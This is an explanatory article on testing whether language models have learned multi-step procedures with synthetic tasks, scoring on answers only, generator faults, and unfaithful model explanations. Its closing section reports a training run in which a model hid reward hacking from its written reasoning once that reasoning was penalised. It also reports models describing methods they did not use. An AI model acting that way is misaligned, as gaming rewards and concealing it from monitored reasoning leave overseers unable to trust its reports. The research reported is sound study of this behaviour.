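# Synthetic tasks with one correct strategy as tests of whether language models have learned procedures

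## What is a single-reference task, and what counts as learning a procedure?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it one token (a small piece of text) at a time. Developers train it by adjusting its weights, the many numbers inside the network, until it predicts existing text well, and usually train it further to follow instructions. Trained models correctly answer many questions that a person would work through in several steps, such as finding the total of a bill or the final value of a variable in a program. But a right answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it. Researchers therefore use artificial tasks with a known method of solution to test whether a model has learned a multi-step procedure.

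A single-reference task is an artificial task in which each item has one correct answer and the designer intends only one strategy to reach it reliably. The term is descriptive and does not name an established family of benchmarks.

### Functions and procedures

A function pairs every allowed input with an output. A procedure is a fixed set of steps that turns any allowed input into an output, with each step using earlier results. The programming textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* (Source Academy online edition) illustrates the difference with square roots. As a function, the square root of x is the number y such that y ≥ 0 and y² = x. Anyone can use that definition to check a proposed root, but it gives no method for finding one. Newton's method finds a root by starting with a guess, dividing x by the guess, averaging the guess with the quotient, and repeating with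 that average as the next guess. For x = 2 and a first guess of 1, the next guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142.

Many procedures can compute the same function. For example, there are many sorting algorithms, and all of them turn the same jumbled list into the same ordered one. The logician Moschovakis (1998) describes mergesort, which splits a list in two, sorts each half and merges the results, as perhaps the simplest of them to define. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, can also be computed in different ways. A digital computer can use a serial algorithm, and a laboratory can use a laser and photographic plates to compute it optically, in parallel. The vision scientist David Marr (1976) used this example in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* to argue that the problem determines what to compute, while the choice of algorithm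 also depends on the available mechanisms. A language model's mechanisms differ from those of a person with a pencil and from those of the short program that a test designer writes, so we can't assume that training leads the model to the designer's method.

Some evaluations deliberately leave method aside. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out a taxonomy of cognitive abilities for Google DeepMind that covers what a system can accomplish and is neutral about how. Saying that a model has learned a procedure, however, is a claim about how it performs the task.

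### A one-digit register

One example task uses a register, a memory cell that holds a single decimal digit. Each instruction adds a number to the digit or doubles it, and the register keeps only the last digit of the result. An example item is "start at 3, add 4, double, add 9, double."

| Instruction | Result | Digit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Add 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Double | 14 | 4 |
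| Add 9 | 13 | 3 |
| Double | 6 | 6 |

The answer is 6. If s is the current digit, adding a replaces s with (s + a) mod 10, and doubling replaces s with 2s mod 10, where "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10.

A generator is a program that produces new items and their correct answers. For the register, it randomly draws a starting digit and a list of instructions, then finds the answer by applying the instructions one at a time, dropping any tens digit after each step. This method is the reference procedure, the strategy the task is meant to test.

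Any other way of answering that gets some or all items right is a rival strategy. One rival is to keep the whole number at each step (7, 14, 23, 46) and take the last digit at the end. Another is to merge the four instructions into a single formula, 2(2(x + 4) + 9) = 4x + 34, and put in x = 3, which gives 46 and so 6. Both are correct on every possible item. Other rivals give the right digit on only some items, and for bad reasons.

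*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced StateBench, a benchmark that includes the closest published task to the register. Its generator writes sequences of 8 to 64,000 updates to a few variables, and in one of its four tiers a variable changes by a fixed amount modulo some number N. Four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the two easier tiers but fell to chance on the modular tier and the hardest tier when the inputs were 10,000 to 64,000 tokens long.

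Answer-only scoring means grading the final output against the reference answer and ignoring any explanation the model gives, since that explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. On the register item, a model that outputs 6 scores a point whatever it writes beforehand. In the synthetic tests of *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a program generates 256 new items at each difficulty, and the score depends only on the token right after the final equals sign. When models answer in free text, a second model can grade them. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) prompts the second model to disregard intermediate reasoning and compare only the final answer with the reference.

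A score means little without its chance floor, the score a model would get by guessing or by always giving the most common answer. *DeltaProduct* (2025) lists the floor for each of its tasks: one half for parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones) and one fifth for arithmetic modulo 5. The register's floor is higher than one tenth, even though there are ten possible digits, because some digits are the right answer more often than others. Suppose the generator draws the starting digit and the added numbers evenly from 0 to 9, and chooses between adding and doubling by a coin toss. Half of all items then end with a doubling, which always leaves an even digit. Each even digit is the right answer to 15% of items and each odd digit to 5%, so a program that always prints 6 scores 15%. The floor also depends on the answer format. StateBench supplies one correct and four incorrect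 final states with each item, so a model that picks among the five has a floor of one fifth. Guessing would score much lower if the model had to write out the final state itself.

### Two senses of "single reference"

The word "reference" may mean the answer or the strategy. In the first sense, a task has a single reference if each item has one correct answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) writes this condition as H(Y|X) = 0, meaning that the input X leaves no uncertainty about the correct output Y. The register satisfies this condition, and so do some tasks from professional work. In *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026), models apply official manuals to individual cases, and the manual determines one set of diagnosis codes for a patient or one offense level for a federal crime.

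In the second sense, only one strategy reaches the answer reliably. A task can fit the first sense without fitting the second. "What is the capital of France?" has one correct answer, but a person can recall it, look it up or read it off a map. *Tasks over Application Manuals* treats an exact match with the reference output as a strict test of whether a system completed the full procedure correctly. The test works only if the task fits both senses, because an experienced clerk who recognizes a common kind of case can write down the right code without opening the manual.

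Multiple-choice questions show most clearly that a task can have one correct answer without requiring one particular method. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) starts with requests that have varied good responses and no unambiguously correct one, and turns each into a choice between two candidate responses, one of them labeled as better. Each item then has a single correct option, but the conversion doesn't force a model to find it in a particular way. The same is true of a task in *StepBench* (2026), in which a model picks the last step of a real-world procedure from four candidates. Someone with a general idea of how such procedures end could often choose correctly without following the earlier steps.

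Even the register has a single strategy only in a loose sense, since the two rival strategies, keeping large numbers and merging the instructions, also always give the right answer. Its designer can hope that every reliable strategy takes account of each instruction that affects the result. Whether this is true depends on the set of items, and a unique answer key does not guarantee it.

Open-ended tasks lack a single reference in both senses. A report, for example, has many acceptable summaries, and writers arrive at them in many ways. Some papers use the phrase differently. *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026) describes scoring cloud configuration files "against a single reference", but that reference is one of many valid configurations. The metrics give partial credit for overlap, but a workable network address that differs from the reference scores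 zero on that entry. A low score may therefore mean only that the model found another good solution, whereas in the register task any digit that differs from the reference is an error.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* points out that a task with several acceptable answers can still be checkable, because a verifier can accept them all. For example, any route out of a maze is acceptable, and a program can test any route. Automatic checking fails when the input does not determine which answers are acceptable.

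### Producing and testing an answer

A forward pass is one run of the network, and it produces one token of output. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the pass turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, updates those lists layer by layer and ends with a score for every possible next token. A model that must print 6 straight after reading the register item has to finish all its work on the item before it outputs that token.

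A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. For the register it might be "7, 4, 3, 6", and each digit, once written, becomes input to the next forward pass. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained networks on running sums with and without a chain of thought. Given modulus 5 and the input 2 1 0 3 4, a network trained to give only the answer learns to output 0, while one trained with a chain of thought learns to output the partial sums 2 3 3 1 0. Answer-only scoring works with either format, because the grader skips the intermediate text.

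Test items are in-distribution if they come from the same sampling method as the training items, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. In-distribution items can still be new. For example, Ebrahimi and colleagues drew their training and validation sequences from one process but kept the two sets strictly separate. For StateBench, researchers trained small models on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and then tested them on sequences of up to 64,000, so the test sequences longer than 256 updates were out-of-distribution in length.

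### Three places a procedure can come from

"The model has learned the register procedure" can describe three quite different experiments.

In one setting, the procedure is in the weights. An experimenter trains a network on thousands of register items and their answers, without any text that states the rule. If the network then answers new items correctly, training has given it some way to compute the function beyond the examples it saw. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this type in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, using breadth-first search, a procedure that explores a graph (a set of linked points) outward from a starting point, nearest points first. They trained a small transformer on 256,000 worked searches, mixed with random sequences to memorize, and it produced the entire search correctly on 93.25% of 10,000 test queries on graphs held out of training. This setting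 can support the strongest claim, that the model learned the procedure in training and keeps it from one use to the next, if the experimenter can rule out other explanations for the correct answers. Outsiders usually cannot inspect a commercial model's training data, so they have a harder time showing that the test items are new to it.

Alternatively, the prompt can state the procedure, for example to keep one digit, apply each instruction in order and drop the tens. Sun, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *L0-Reasoning Bench*, gave models a short Python program, four worked runs of it and a fresh input, to test whether models could execute simple rules without having to discover an algorithm. They graded every line of the model's run, which is stricter than grading only the answer. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) applies the same idea to lists of arithmetic steps. Success on these tasks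 supports the claim that a model can execute a stated procedure. The model must have learned in training how to add, double and follow directions, but it need not have learned this particular procedure, and there is no reason to expect it to carry out the procedure without the prompt.

The third kind of experiment withholds the rule and shows examples. For instance, a designer could hide the four register instructions and show only the starting and final digits. If 3 gives 6 and 1 gives 8, "subtract from 9" fits both, but a third example, 2 gives 2, rules it out. Designers therefore try to guarantee identifiability, meaning that the examples are enough to single out the intended rule. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) does this in a text adventure. In one task, a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that defeats it, and the guardian's role determines the color.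 The demonstrations include pairs of guardians that share one attribute and differ in the other, since otherwise a player could not tell which attribute determines size and which determines color. *InductionBench* (2025) likewise includes a set of input–output pairs that in theory is enough to recover the hidden function.

Such guarantees apply only to the function, not to the procedure used to compute it. "Add 4, double, add 9, double" and "multiply by 4, add 4" give the same final digit for each of the ten starting digits, so even a complete list of results would not show which procedure was used.

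In-context learning is a model's adaptation to the contents of its prompt, as opposed to in-weights learning, which happens during training. It leaves the weights unchanged, so, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, whatever the model picked up is lost between calls. Researchers have disputed whether this counts as learning since *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, left open whether examples in a prompt teach a model a new task or lead it to recognize a pattern from training. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found evidence of both. Some components of the network mainly identify the set of possible answers, and others push the output toward the correct one. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, accepts that the process meets a formal definition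 of learning, but concludes from uneven accuracy on formally similar tasks that it generalizes only in a limited way.

In this third setting, right answers on new inputs can support the claim that a model inferred a rule that gives the right outputs and applied it within one prompt. Wrong answers are harder to interpret, because the model may have inferred the wrong rule or made a mistake applying the right one. Zheng and colleagues found that having to carry out the rule step by step was itself a source of difficulty.

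## When are right answers alone evidence of a procedure?

A model that answers new register items correctly may have worked through the instructions one at a time, or it may have reached the same digits in some other way. Right answers are evidence of the procedure to the extent that they rule out the other ways. The tester lists the other strategies a model could plausibly use and shows that each would probably have produced some wrong answers. This argument can be strong, but it can't prove that the model used the procedure, because the model may have used a strategy nobody thought of.

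### Why answers cannot prove a procedure

Any finite set of right answers fits more than one procedure. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers fit ordinary addition, or "plus", but they also fit "quus", a function that equals the sum when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. The two differ only on problems the person hasn't done, such as 68 and 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke used the example to ask what makes it true that a person means plus, but it applies to tests as well. A network could follow the register's instructions on items of up to 20 steps and print 0 on anything longer, and no test with 20 steps or fewer would expose it.

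Another philosopher, Ned Block, described a rival that looks up its answers instead of working them out. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines programmers who write down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party replies sensibly. When a person types a sentence, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the second line. After the person's next sentence, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth. It can continue for the full hour, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. A table of register items and their answers would work the same way.

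Block considered the objection that no such machine could exist. If there are roughly 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, and an hour of conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, since he was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. That reply doesn't apply to tests of language models, because the claim that a particular network has learned a procedure is about a physical object of limited size. We can dismiss any rival mechanism that would not fit inside the network.

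### Too many items to store

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque uses the limits of storage to counter arguments like Block's. He imagines a person who can't add but is given lists of twenty 10-digit numbers and a book with the sum of every possible list. The book would need 10^200 entries, while the universe has, by Levesque's figure, only about 10^100 atoms. A partial table of 10^20 entries, which Levesque puts at the limit of what engineers could build, would be useless because it would almost never contain a random list.

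A second book, no longer than a pamphlet, contains a table of the sums of two single digits and four short procedures for adding column by column and carrying. Levesque argues that a person who memorizes it really learns to add, even without knowing that the procedure is called addition.

The same reasoning applies to the register. If it has 12 possible instructions (add any number from 0 to 9, double, and triple), there are 10 × 12^n different items with n instructions. With four instructions that makes 207,360 items, few enough for a model to store. With 20 instructions there are about 4 × 10^22, and a network with a trillion weights would have to keep some 40 billion answers in each weight to store all the answers. The procedure needs only a table of 120 entries, one for each combination of digit and instruction, and a rule for applying them in turn.

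In the Turing Test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text conversation. Replying to Block, Shieber (2007) argues in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that a test should establish that the machine can reply sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This condition rules out memorizing all the replies. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) uses the age of the universe to estimate how long a test a memorizing machine could pass.

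Ruling out a complete table leaves many other explanations for right answers. Levesque mentions a person who phones a friend or uses a calculator. Similarly, a language model that can run code can write a short program for the register and copy the output. No choice of test items can rule this out, so the tester has to take the tool away. A network could also store the effect of every pair of instructions (1,440 entries) and take two steps at a time, or combine many neighboring instructions in parallel. A model can also memorize particular items from its training data, so the test items have to be new.

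### Many items and separating items

Most rivals are rough methods that give the right digit on some items and the wrong one on others. If a rival agrees with the reference procedure on a fraction p of random items, it gets all n items in a random test right with probability p^n. A rival that agrees on 80% of items therefore gets 50 out of 50 with probability 0.8^50, or about 0.00001. Models occasionally make mistakes, but the argument still holds if there are only a few. The 80% rival would get at least 48 of the 50 items right in only about one in 800 tests.

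Shieber compares this kind of inference to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red region of unknown size. If 75 of 100 darts hit red, the region very probably covers more than half of the board. Similarly, a system that can answer fewer than half of all possible questions has at most an e^(−k/16) chance of getting three quarters of k randomly chosen questions right. The bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. However, this supports only the conclusion that the system can answer more than half of the questions from which the tester drew the sample.

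Random items are much less effective at ruling out a rival procedure that is nearly always right. A rival that agrees with the reference procedure on 99.9% of items has a 0.95 probability of passing 50 random ones. If the two procedures seemed equally likely before the test, they would still seem almost equally likely after 50 right answers, whereas the odds against the 80% rival would have risen to 70,000 to 1. The tester would need about 3,000 random items to have a 95% chance of catching the 99.9% rival.

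A separating item is one where the reference procedure and a named rival give different answers. One such item is enough to catch a rival that always makes its characteristic mistake. For example, a network might treat four or more doublings in a row as three. If a generator builds each item by picking 20 instructions uniformly at random from the 12, only about one item in 1,300 contains four doublings in a row, so a random test would usually miss the fault. The item "Start at 1, double, double, double, double" exposes it, because the correct answer is 6 and the faulty method gives 8.

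The earlier item, "start at 3, add 4, double, add 9, double", distinguishes the reference procedure from only some of its rivals. The table shows the results of the same four instructions when they start from 3 and from 4.

| Strategy | Start at 3 | Start at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Apply every instruction in order | 6 | 0 |
| Do the additions first, then the doublings | 4 | 8 |
| Do the doublings first, then the additions | 5 | 9 |
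| Skip the doublings | 6 | 7 |
| Apply only the last instruction | 6 | 8 |
| Always answer 6 | 6 | 6 |

The item that starts at 3 catches both strategies that ignore the order of the instructions. It doesn't catch a model that skips the doublings, applies only the last instruction or always prints 6, because all three give the correct answer, 6. The item that starts at 4 catches all five strategies, and the wrong digit suggests which one the model used. A small change to the instructions can also stop an item from separating a wrong strategy from the correct one. If the third instruction were "add 5" instead of "add 9", doing the additions first would give the right answer from any starting digit.

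No test item can distinguish the reference procedure from another method that always gives the right answer. Two such methods came up in the discussion of the register: keeping the whole number until the end, and merging the instructions into one formula. Right answers can therefore support the claim that a model uses some method that accounts for every relevant instruction and its place in the order, but they can't show which one.

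Designers can write the generator so that a shortcut gives a different answer from the correct procedure. *The NCRI domains* documents the tasks of nocot-bench, a benchmark for models that answer without a chain of thought. In one task, the model gives the total weight of the lowest-weight path between two points in a network of weighted links. An obvious shortcut is to take the available link with the lowest weight at each point. The generator makes only items in which this greedy route has a higher total weight than the best path. In one of the easiest items, the greedy route from F to B has a total weight of 27, and the best path has a total weight of 13.

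A generator's rules can also make an unintended shortcut possible. In another nocot-bench task, the model sees a list of sums and must find the most common result. The generator never repeated a wrong result more than twice, so a model could always be right by reading down the list and stopping at the first result it met three times. The developers found this when they searched for shortcuts, and they changed the wrong results in a later version. In a third task, one statement in a list of distances between trail markers is false. Checking the distances among three markers at a time solves a larger share of the items as the lists get longer, even though longer lists look harder.

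### Tests of machines with a limited number of states

Computer scientists encountered a more exact version of Kripke's problem when they studied how to test finite state machines. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states, and each input moves it to a state and produces an output. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains why no finite set of tests can show that an unknown machine matches its specification. If the longest test has N inputs, the machine may behave correctly for N inputs and incorrectly after that.

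Limiting the number of states the unknown machine can have changes the result. Vaandrager and Melse trace this idea to Moore (1956) and Hennie (1964). Vasilevskii (1973) and Chow (1978) later showed independently how to build a complete set of tests if the machine has at most a fixed number of states more than the specification. The size of this set stays manageable as the specification grows.

The register, for example, is a finite state machine with ten states, one for each digit, and 12 inputs. Suppose an unknown machine reads the instructions one at a time, has at most ten states, and prints a digit that depends only on its current state. The tester begins with ten items that have no instructions, such as "start at 3", with the answer 3. If the machine passes, it has ten states with ten different outputs, so each output identifies the state. The tester then gives it the 120 items with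 a single instruction, which check every move from one state to another. A machine that passes all 130 items must be right on items of any length, because a longer item only strings together moves that the tester has already checked.

If the machine may have one extra state, this eleventh state could also print 7 but lead to a wrong digit after the next instruction, and the tester would need items with two instructions to find it. With e extra states, the tester needs every item of up to e + 1 instructions. The longest items number 1,440 for one extra state, 17,280 for two and about 30 million for five. The number of tests in the general method of Vasilevskii and Chow grows at the same rate. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the method takes on the order of s² × i^(e+1) tests for a specification with s states and i inputs.

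The limit on states rules out quus-like rivals without any test. A machine that follows 20 instructions and then prints 0 must count the instructions as well as track the current digit, which takes about 200 states instead of ten.

We rarely know such a limit. Vaandrager and Melse note that each additional yes-or-no variable inside a machine can double its number of states, so assuming a small number is usually unreasonable. They instead assume that every state of the machine lies within a few inputs of a situation on a chosen list, and they prove that two established ways of building tests find every fault in this much larger class of machines. A transformer holds many numbers at once and reads the whole item in parallel, so neither assumption applies to it directly. People who test language models must justify their choice of rivals using what they know about the task, the training data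 and the network.

### Conditions on the items

A model can answer some items correctly without carrying out the full procedure. Variations on the register suggest four conditions that a set of items should meet.

1. The order of the steps must matter. If every instruction is an addition, a model can add up the numbers in any order and keep the last digit. Multiplications prevent this, but only where they come between additions, since a run of additions still collapses into one sum. An item with 20 instructions picked evenly from the 12 has on average only 3.3 multiplications, so it tests the order of far fewer than 20 steps. A generator that alternates additions and multiplications does better.

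2. Every step must be able to change the answer. An instruction such as "set to 5" makes all earlier steps irrelevant. If it replaced "triple" among the 12 instructions, only about nine of the 20 instructions in an average item would affect the answer, and a model that read just the last ten would get at least 58% of items right. The number of steps in an item can therefore be much smaller than it looks. For this reason, one version of a nocot-bench task on short computer programs grades difficulty by the number of dependent steps that actually run.

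3. A mistake along the way must lead to a wrong answer. Doubling hides some mistakes, because 2 and 7 both lead to 4. If a model slips to a random wrong digit just before a doubling, it still ends up with the right digit one time in nine. Tripling sends the ten digits to ten different digits, so any single error carries through to the answer. The nocot-bench task closest to the register has steps such as "if it is bigger than 10, subtract 9; otherwise double it", which turns both 11 and 1 into 2. *The NCRI domains* warns that a wrong intermediate number in this task can still lead to the right final one.

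4. Partial work must not narrow down the answer. A final doubling leaves only five possible answers, so a model that knows this can score 1 in 5 by guessing. Additions after the last doubling don't help, since they alone decide whether the answer is odd or even. Replacing doubling with tripling makes all ten digits equally common but leaves a different gap. Tripling keeps odd digits odd and even digits even, so a model can count the odd numbers in the item, in any order, and again narrow the answer to five digits. A register that kept the remainder after division by 7 and used tripling would have neither gap, because 7 has no smaller factors.

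A designer can look for such gaps by trying deliberately simple programs on the task. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) presents a collection of 50 generators and a checklist for designers. One check is how well a program does using only the frequency of each answer, or the words, length or formatting of the prompt. If it scores well above chance, the paper advises the designer to rebalance the answers, remove the cues or drop that version of the task.

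### One correct answer per item

When a task has several valid answers, requiring an exact match with one stored solution can fail a model that followed the procedure correctly. One remedy is a scorer that accepts any valid answer, such as any route out of a maze. In Reasoning Core, the scorers execute plans, compile proofs and ignore the order of elements in a set. This is fair to the model, but it makes a right answer weaker evidence of the procedure, because a model can pass with any method that finds a valid answer. Another remedy is a canonical answer, which a fixed rule selects from the valid ones. Reasoning Core does this for its training examples. In the planning task, the stored answer is a shortest plan, and a rule about the order of actions breaks ties. A designer who requires an exact match with a canonical answer has to state the rule in the prompt. Otherwise a model may lose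 points only because it didn't know the convention.

Designers can also discard ambiguous items. One Reasoning Core generator keeps only game positions with a single best move, and another keeps only incomplete proofs that just one candidate line can complete.

In some tasks, the subject matter guarantees a unique answer. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TF-Bench, a benchmark for type inference in the programming language Haskell. A type signature specifies what kinds of input a function takes and what kind of output it returns. TF-Bench has 188 functions from Haskell's standard library, each with the signatures of the functions it calls, and the model has to supply each function's own signature.

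One of the functions is `break`, which splits a list at the first element that passes a test `p`. Its definition is `break p = span (not . p)`, where `span` takes a test and a list and returns two lists, and `not` swaps true and false. Since `not` takes a true-or-false value, `p` must take an element and return true or false. So `break` takes a test and a list and returns two lists. Each function has one correct signature, apart from the arbitrary names of the type variables, and the Haskell compiler checks whether the model's signature is equivalent to it.

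A model can give the only correct answer without inferring it. The standard library is older than any language model, so a model may recall the signature of `break`. He et al. therefore made a second version of the tasks, replacing all the meaningful names with arbitrary labels such as `f1` and `T1`. Type inference still leads to the same signature, written in the new labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) got 90.42% of the original tasks right and 55.85% of the renamed ones, so about 65 of its 170 or so correct answers depended in some way on the names. Recall is the obvious explanation, but meaningless labels also make a program harder to read, which might cause more mistakes even in a model that does infer the types.

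### Faults in the generators

These arguments all depend on the stored answers being correct and the scorer working as intended. Sileo and colleagues checked this for Reasoning Gym and SynLogic, two public collections of generators that developers also use to train models. They confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine SynLogic generators, counting only faults that affect the default settings.

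Some scoring faults give credit for wrong answers. One Reasoning Gym task is a true-or-false question based on the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. The scorer converts both the model's answer and the stored answer to truth values, but it counts any nonempty text as true. Every nonempty answer therefore gets full marks, so a perfect score is no evidence that the model has learned the procedure.

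Other faults can cause a model that follows the right procedure to be marked wrong. Futoshiki is a number puzzle with "less than" and "greater than" signs between some cells. SynLogic's futoshiki generator fills in a grid and then picks the signs at random, regardless of the numbers. With the usual four signs, only one stored solution in 16 obeys all the signs in its own puzzle.

SynLogic's Minesweeper task favors a shortcut. The prompt asks for all the hidden cells that must contain mines, but the generator finds only those that follow from a single revealed number. A model that considers only one number at a time therefore matches the stored answer every time, while a model that finds more mines by combining clues is marked wrong.

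Sileo and colleagues found the faults partly by having language models review the source code, prompts, stored answers and scorers. They also had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answer items at the easiest settings, and flagged every answer that did not get full marks. Stronger models and then people examined the flagged answers, and the researchers reproduced each confirmed fault by hand. Testing with the small model can't reveal a scorer that is too generous, because answers that get full marks aren't flagged.

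Sileo and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was neither independent nor blinded. They had repeatedly corrected their own collection before comparing it with the other two, and they don't present the counts as a ranking. Reports of individual faults are easier to trust than the totals because anyone can confirm them in the public code. Simple checks would catch some of these faults before a test is used. For example, every Reasoning Core generator has a check that its scorer gives full marks to the stored answer and rejects at least one answer taken from unrelated items.

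## Why is the model's own explanation left out of the score?

The model's explanation of which strategy it used is left out of the score because it is more text from the same model, and it can be false even when the answer is right.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In the best-documented example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. They built a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million features, which are units that often respond to one recognizable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They then graphed which features led to the answer and how those features influenced one another.

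The graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit exactly. It includes a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, the estimate can be off by as much as four and the answer will still be correct.

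The last-digit path resembles the table of one-digit sums that children memorize. The rest of the model's method differs from the schoolbook one, which finds the tens digit by adding 3, 5 and a carried 1. But when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so it had not switched to carrying.

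Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums differently from how it learns to do them. It learns to explain them by imitating explanations in its training text, which people wrote about their own methods. But it has to learn to do the sums "in its head" without any such hints, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The reply about carrying is a good description of how people add, but not of what the model did.

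The graph comes from an imitation of the original model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. In one test, the model predicts the year that volume 36 of a journal came out, which also requires adding a 6 and a 9. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The example therefore shows that a model's explanation can differ from its method, but not how often this happens.

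A grader who gave marks for explanations would have credited Claude 3.5 Haiku with carrying the 1, a procedure it did not use. The same grader would have taken marks away from a model that did carry the 1 but described it clumsily.

### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

The model described carrying only after it had answered, so the description could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can affect it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested how often it does. They gave eight multiple-choice tests to a model with 175 billion weights, cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems called AQuA.

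The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers had another model change the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the original model calculated 6% and chose a wrong option, so it was clearly using the text. Across the eight tests, inserting mistakes gave nearly the same ranking as cutting the reasoning short.

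More capable models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, writing out reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter one. On generated addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, larger models more often gave the same answer with and without written working, as did models given easier sums.

These experiments measure whether the model's answer depends on its written reasoning, not whether that reasoning accurately describes how the model reached the answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate way to see the model's internal process. Later researchers could see part of it. In one of Anthropic's 2025 examples, Claude wrote out how to find the square root of 0.64, and its internal features represented the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine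 of a large number, Claude sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no evidence it had done. When the prompt hinted at an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from that answer to choose its steps.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the written reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers inside the network as input. They also interrupted the model and made it answer at once. Finally, they had another model judge whether the reasoning so far had reached an answer.

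On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly need recall, the probe and the interruptions were accurate from the beginning, but the model reading the text could not identify the answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the text-reading model grew during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

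The paper calls the reasoning on easy questions "performative". Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, explains in its blog post *Reasoning Theater* that the word does not imply deception. The extra text is not all useless either, since a model may keep checking an answer it already favors. But when Boppana and colleagues stopped the models as soon as the probe was confident, they cut up to 80% of the text on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

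The same may well be true of the register. If an item is short enough for a model to solve before writing anything, a correct list of digits is weak evidence that the answer came from that list. On a long item, the answer is more likely to depend on what the model writes.

### What happens when training acts on the reasoning

Developers use many task generators for training as well as testing. If the score included the model's written steps, training would reward whatever text passed the grader, whether or not the model had used those steps to find the answer.

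Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a related case in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the training reward without doing the intended task) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Over the training run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks left out of the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

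In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training signal, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the finding in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

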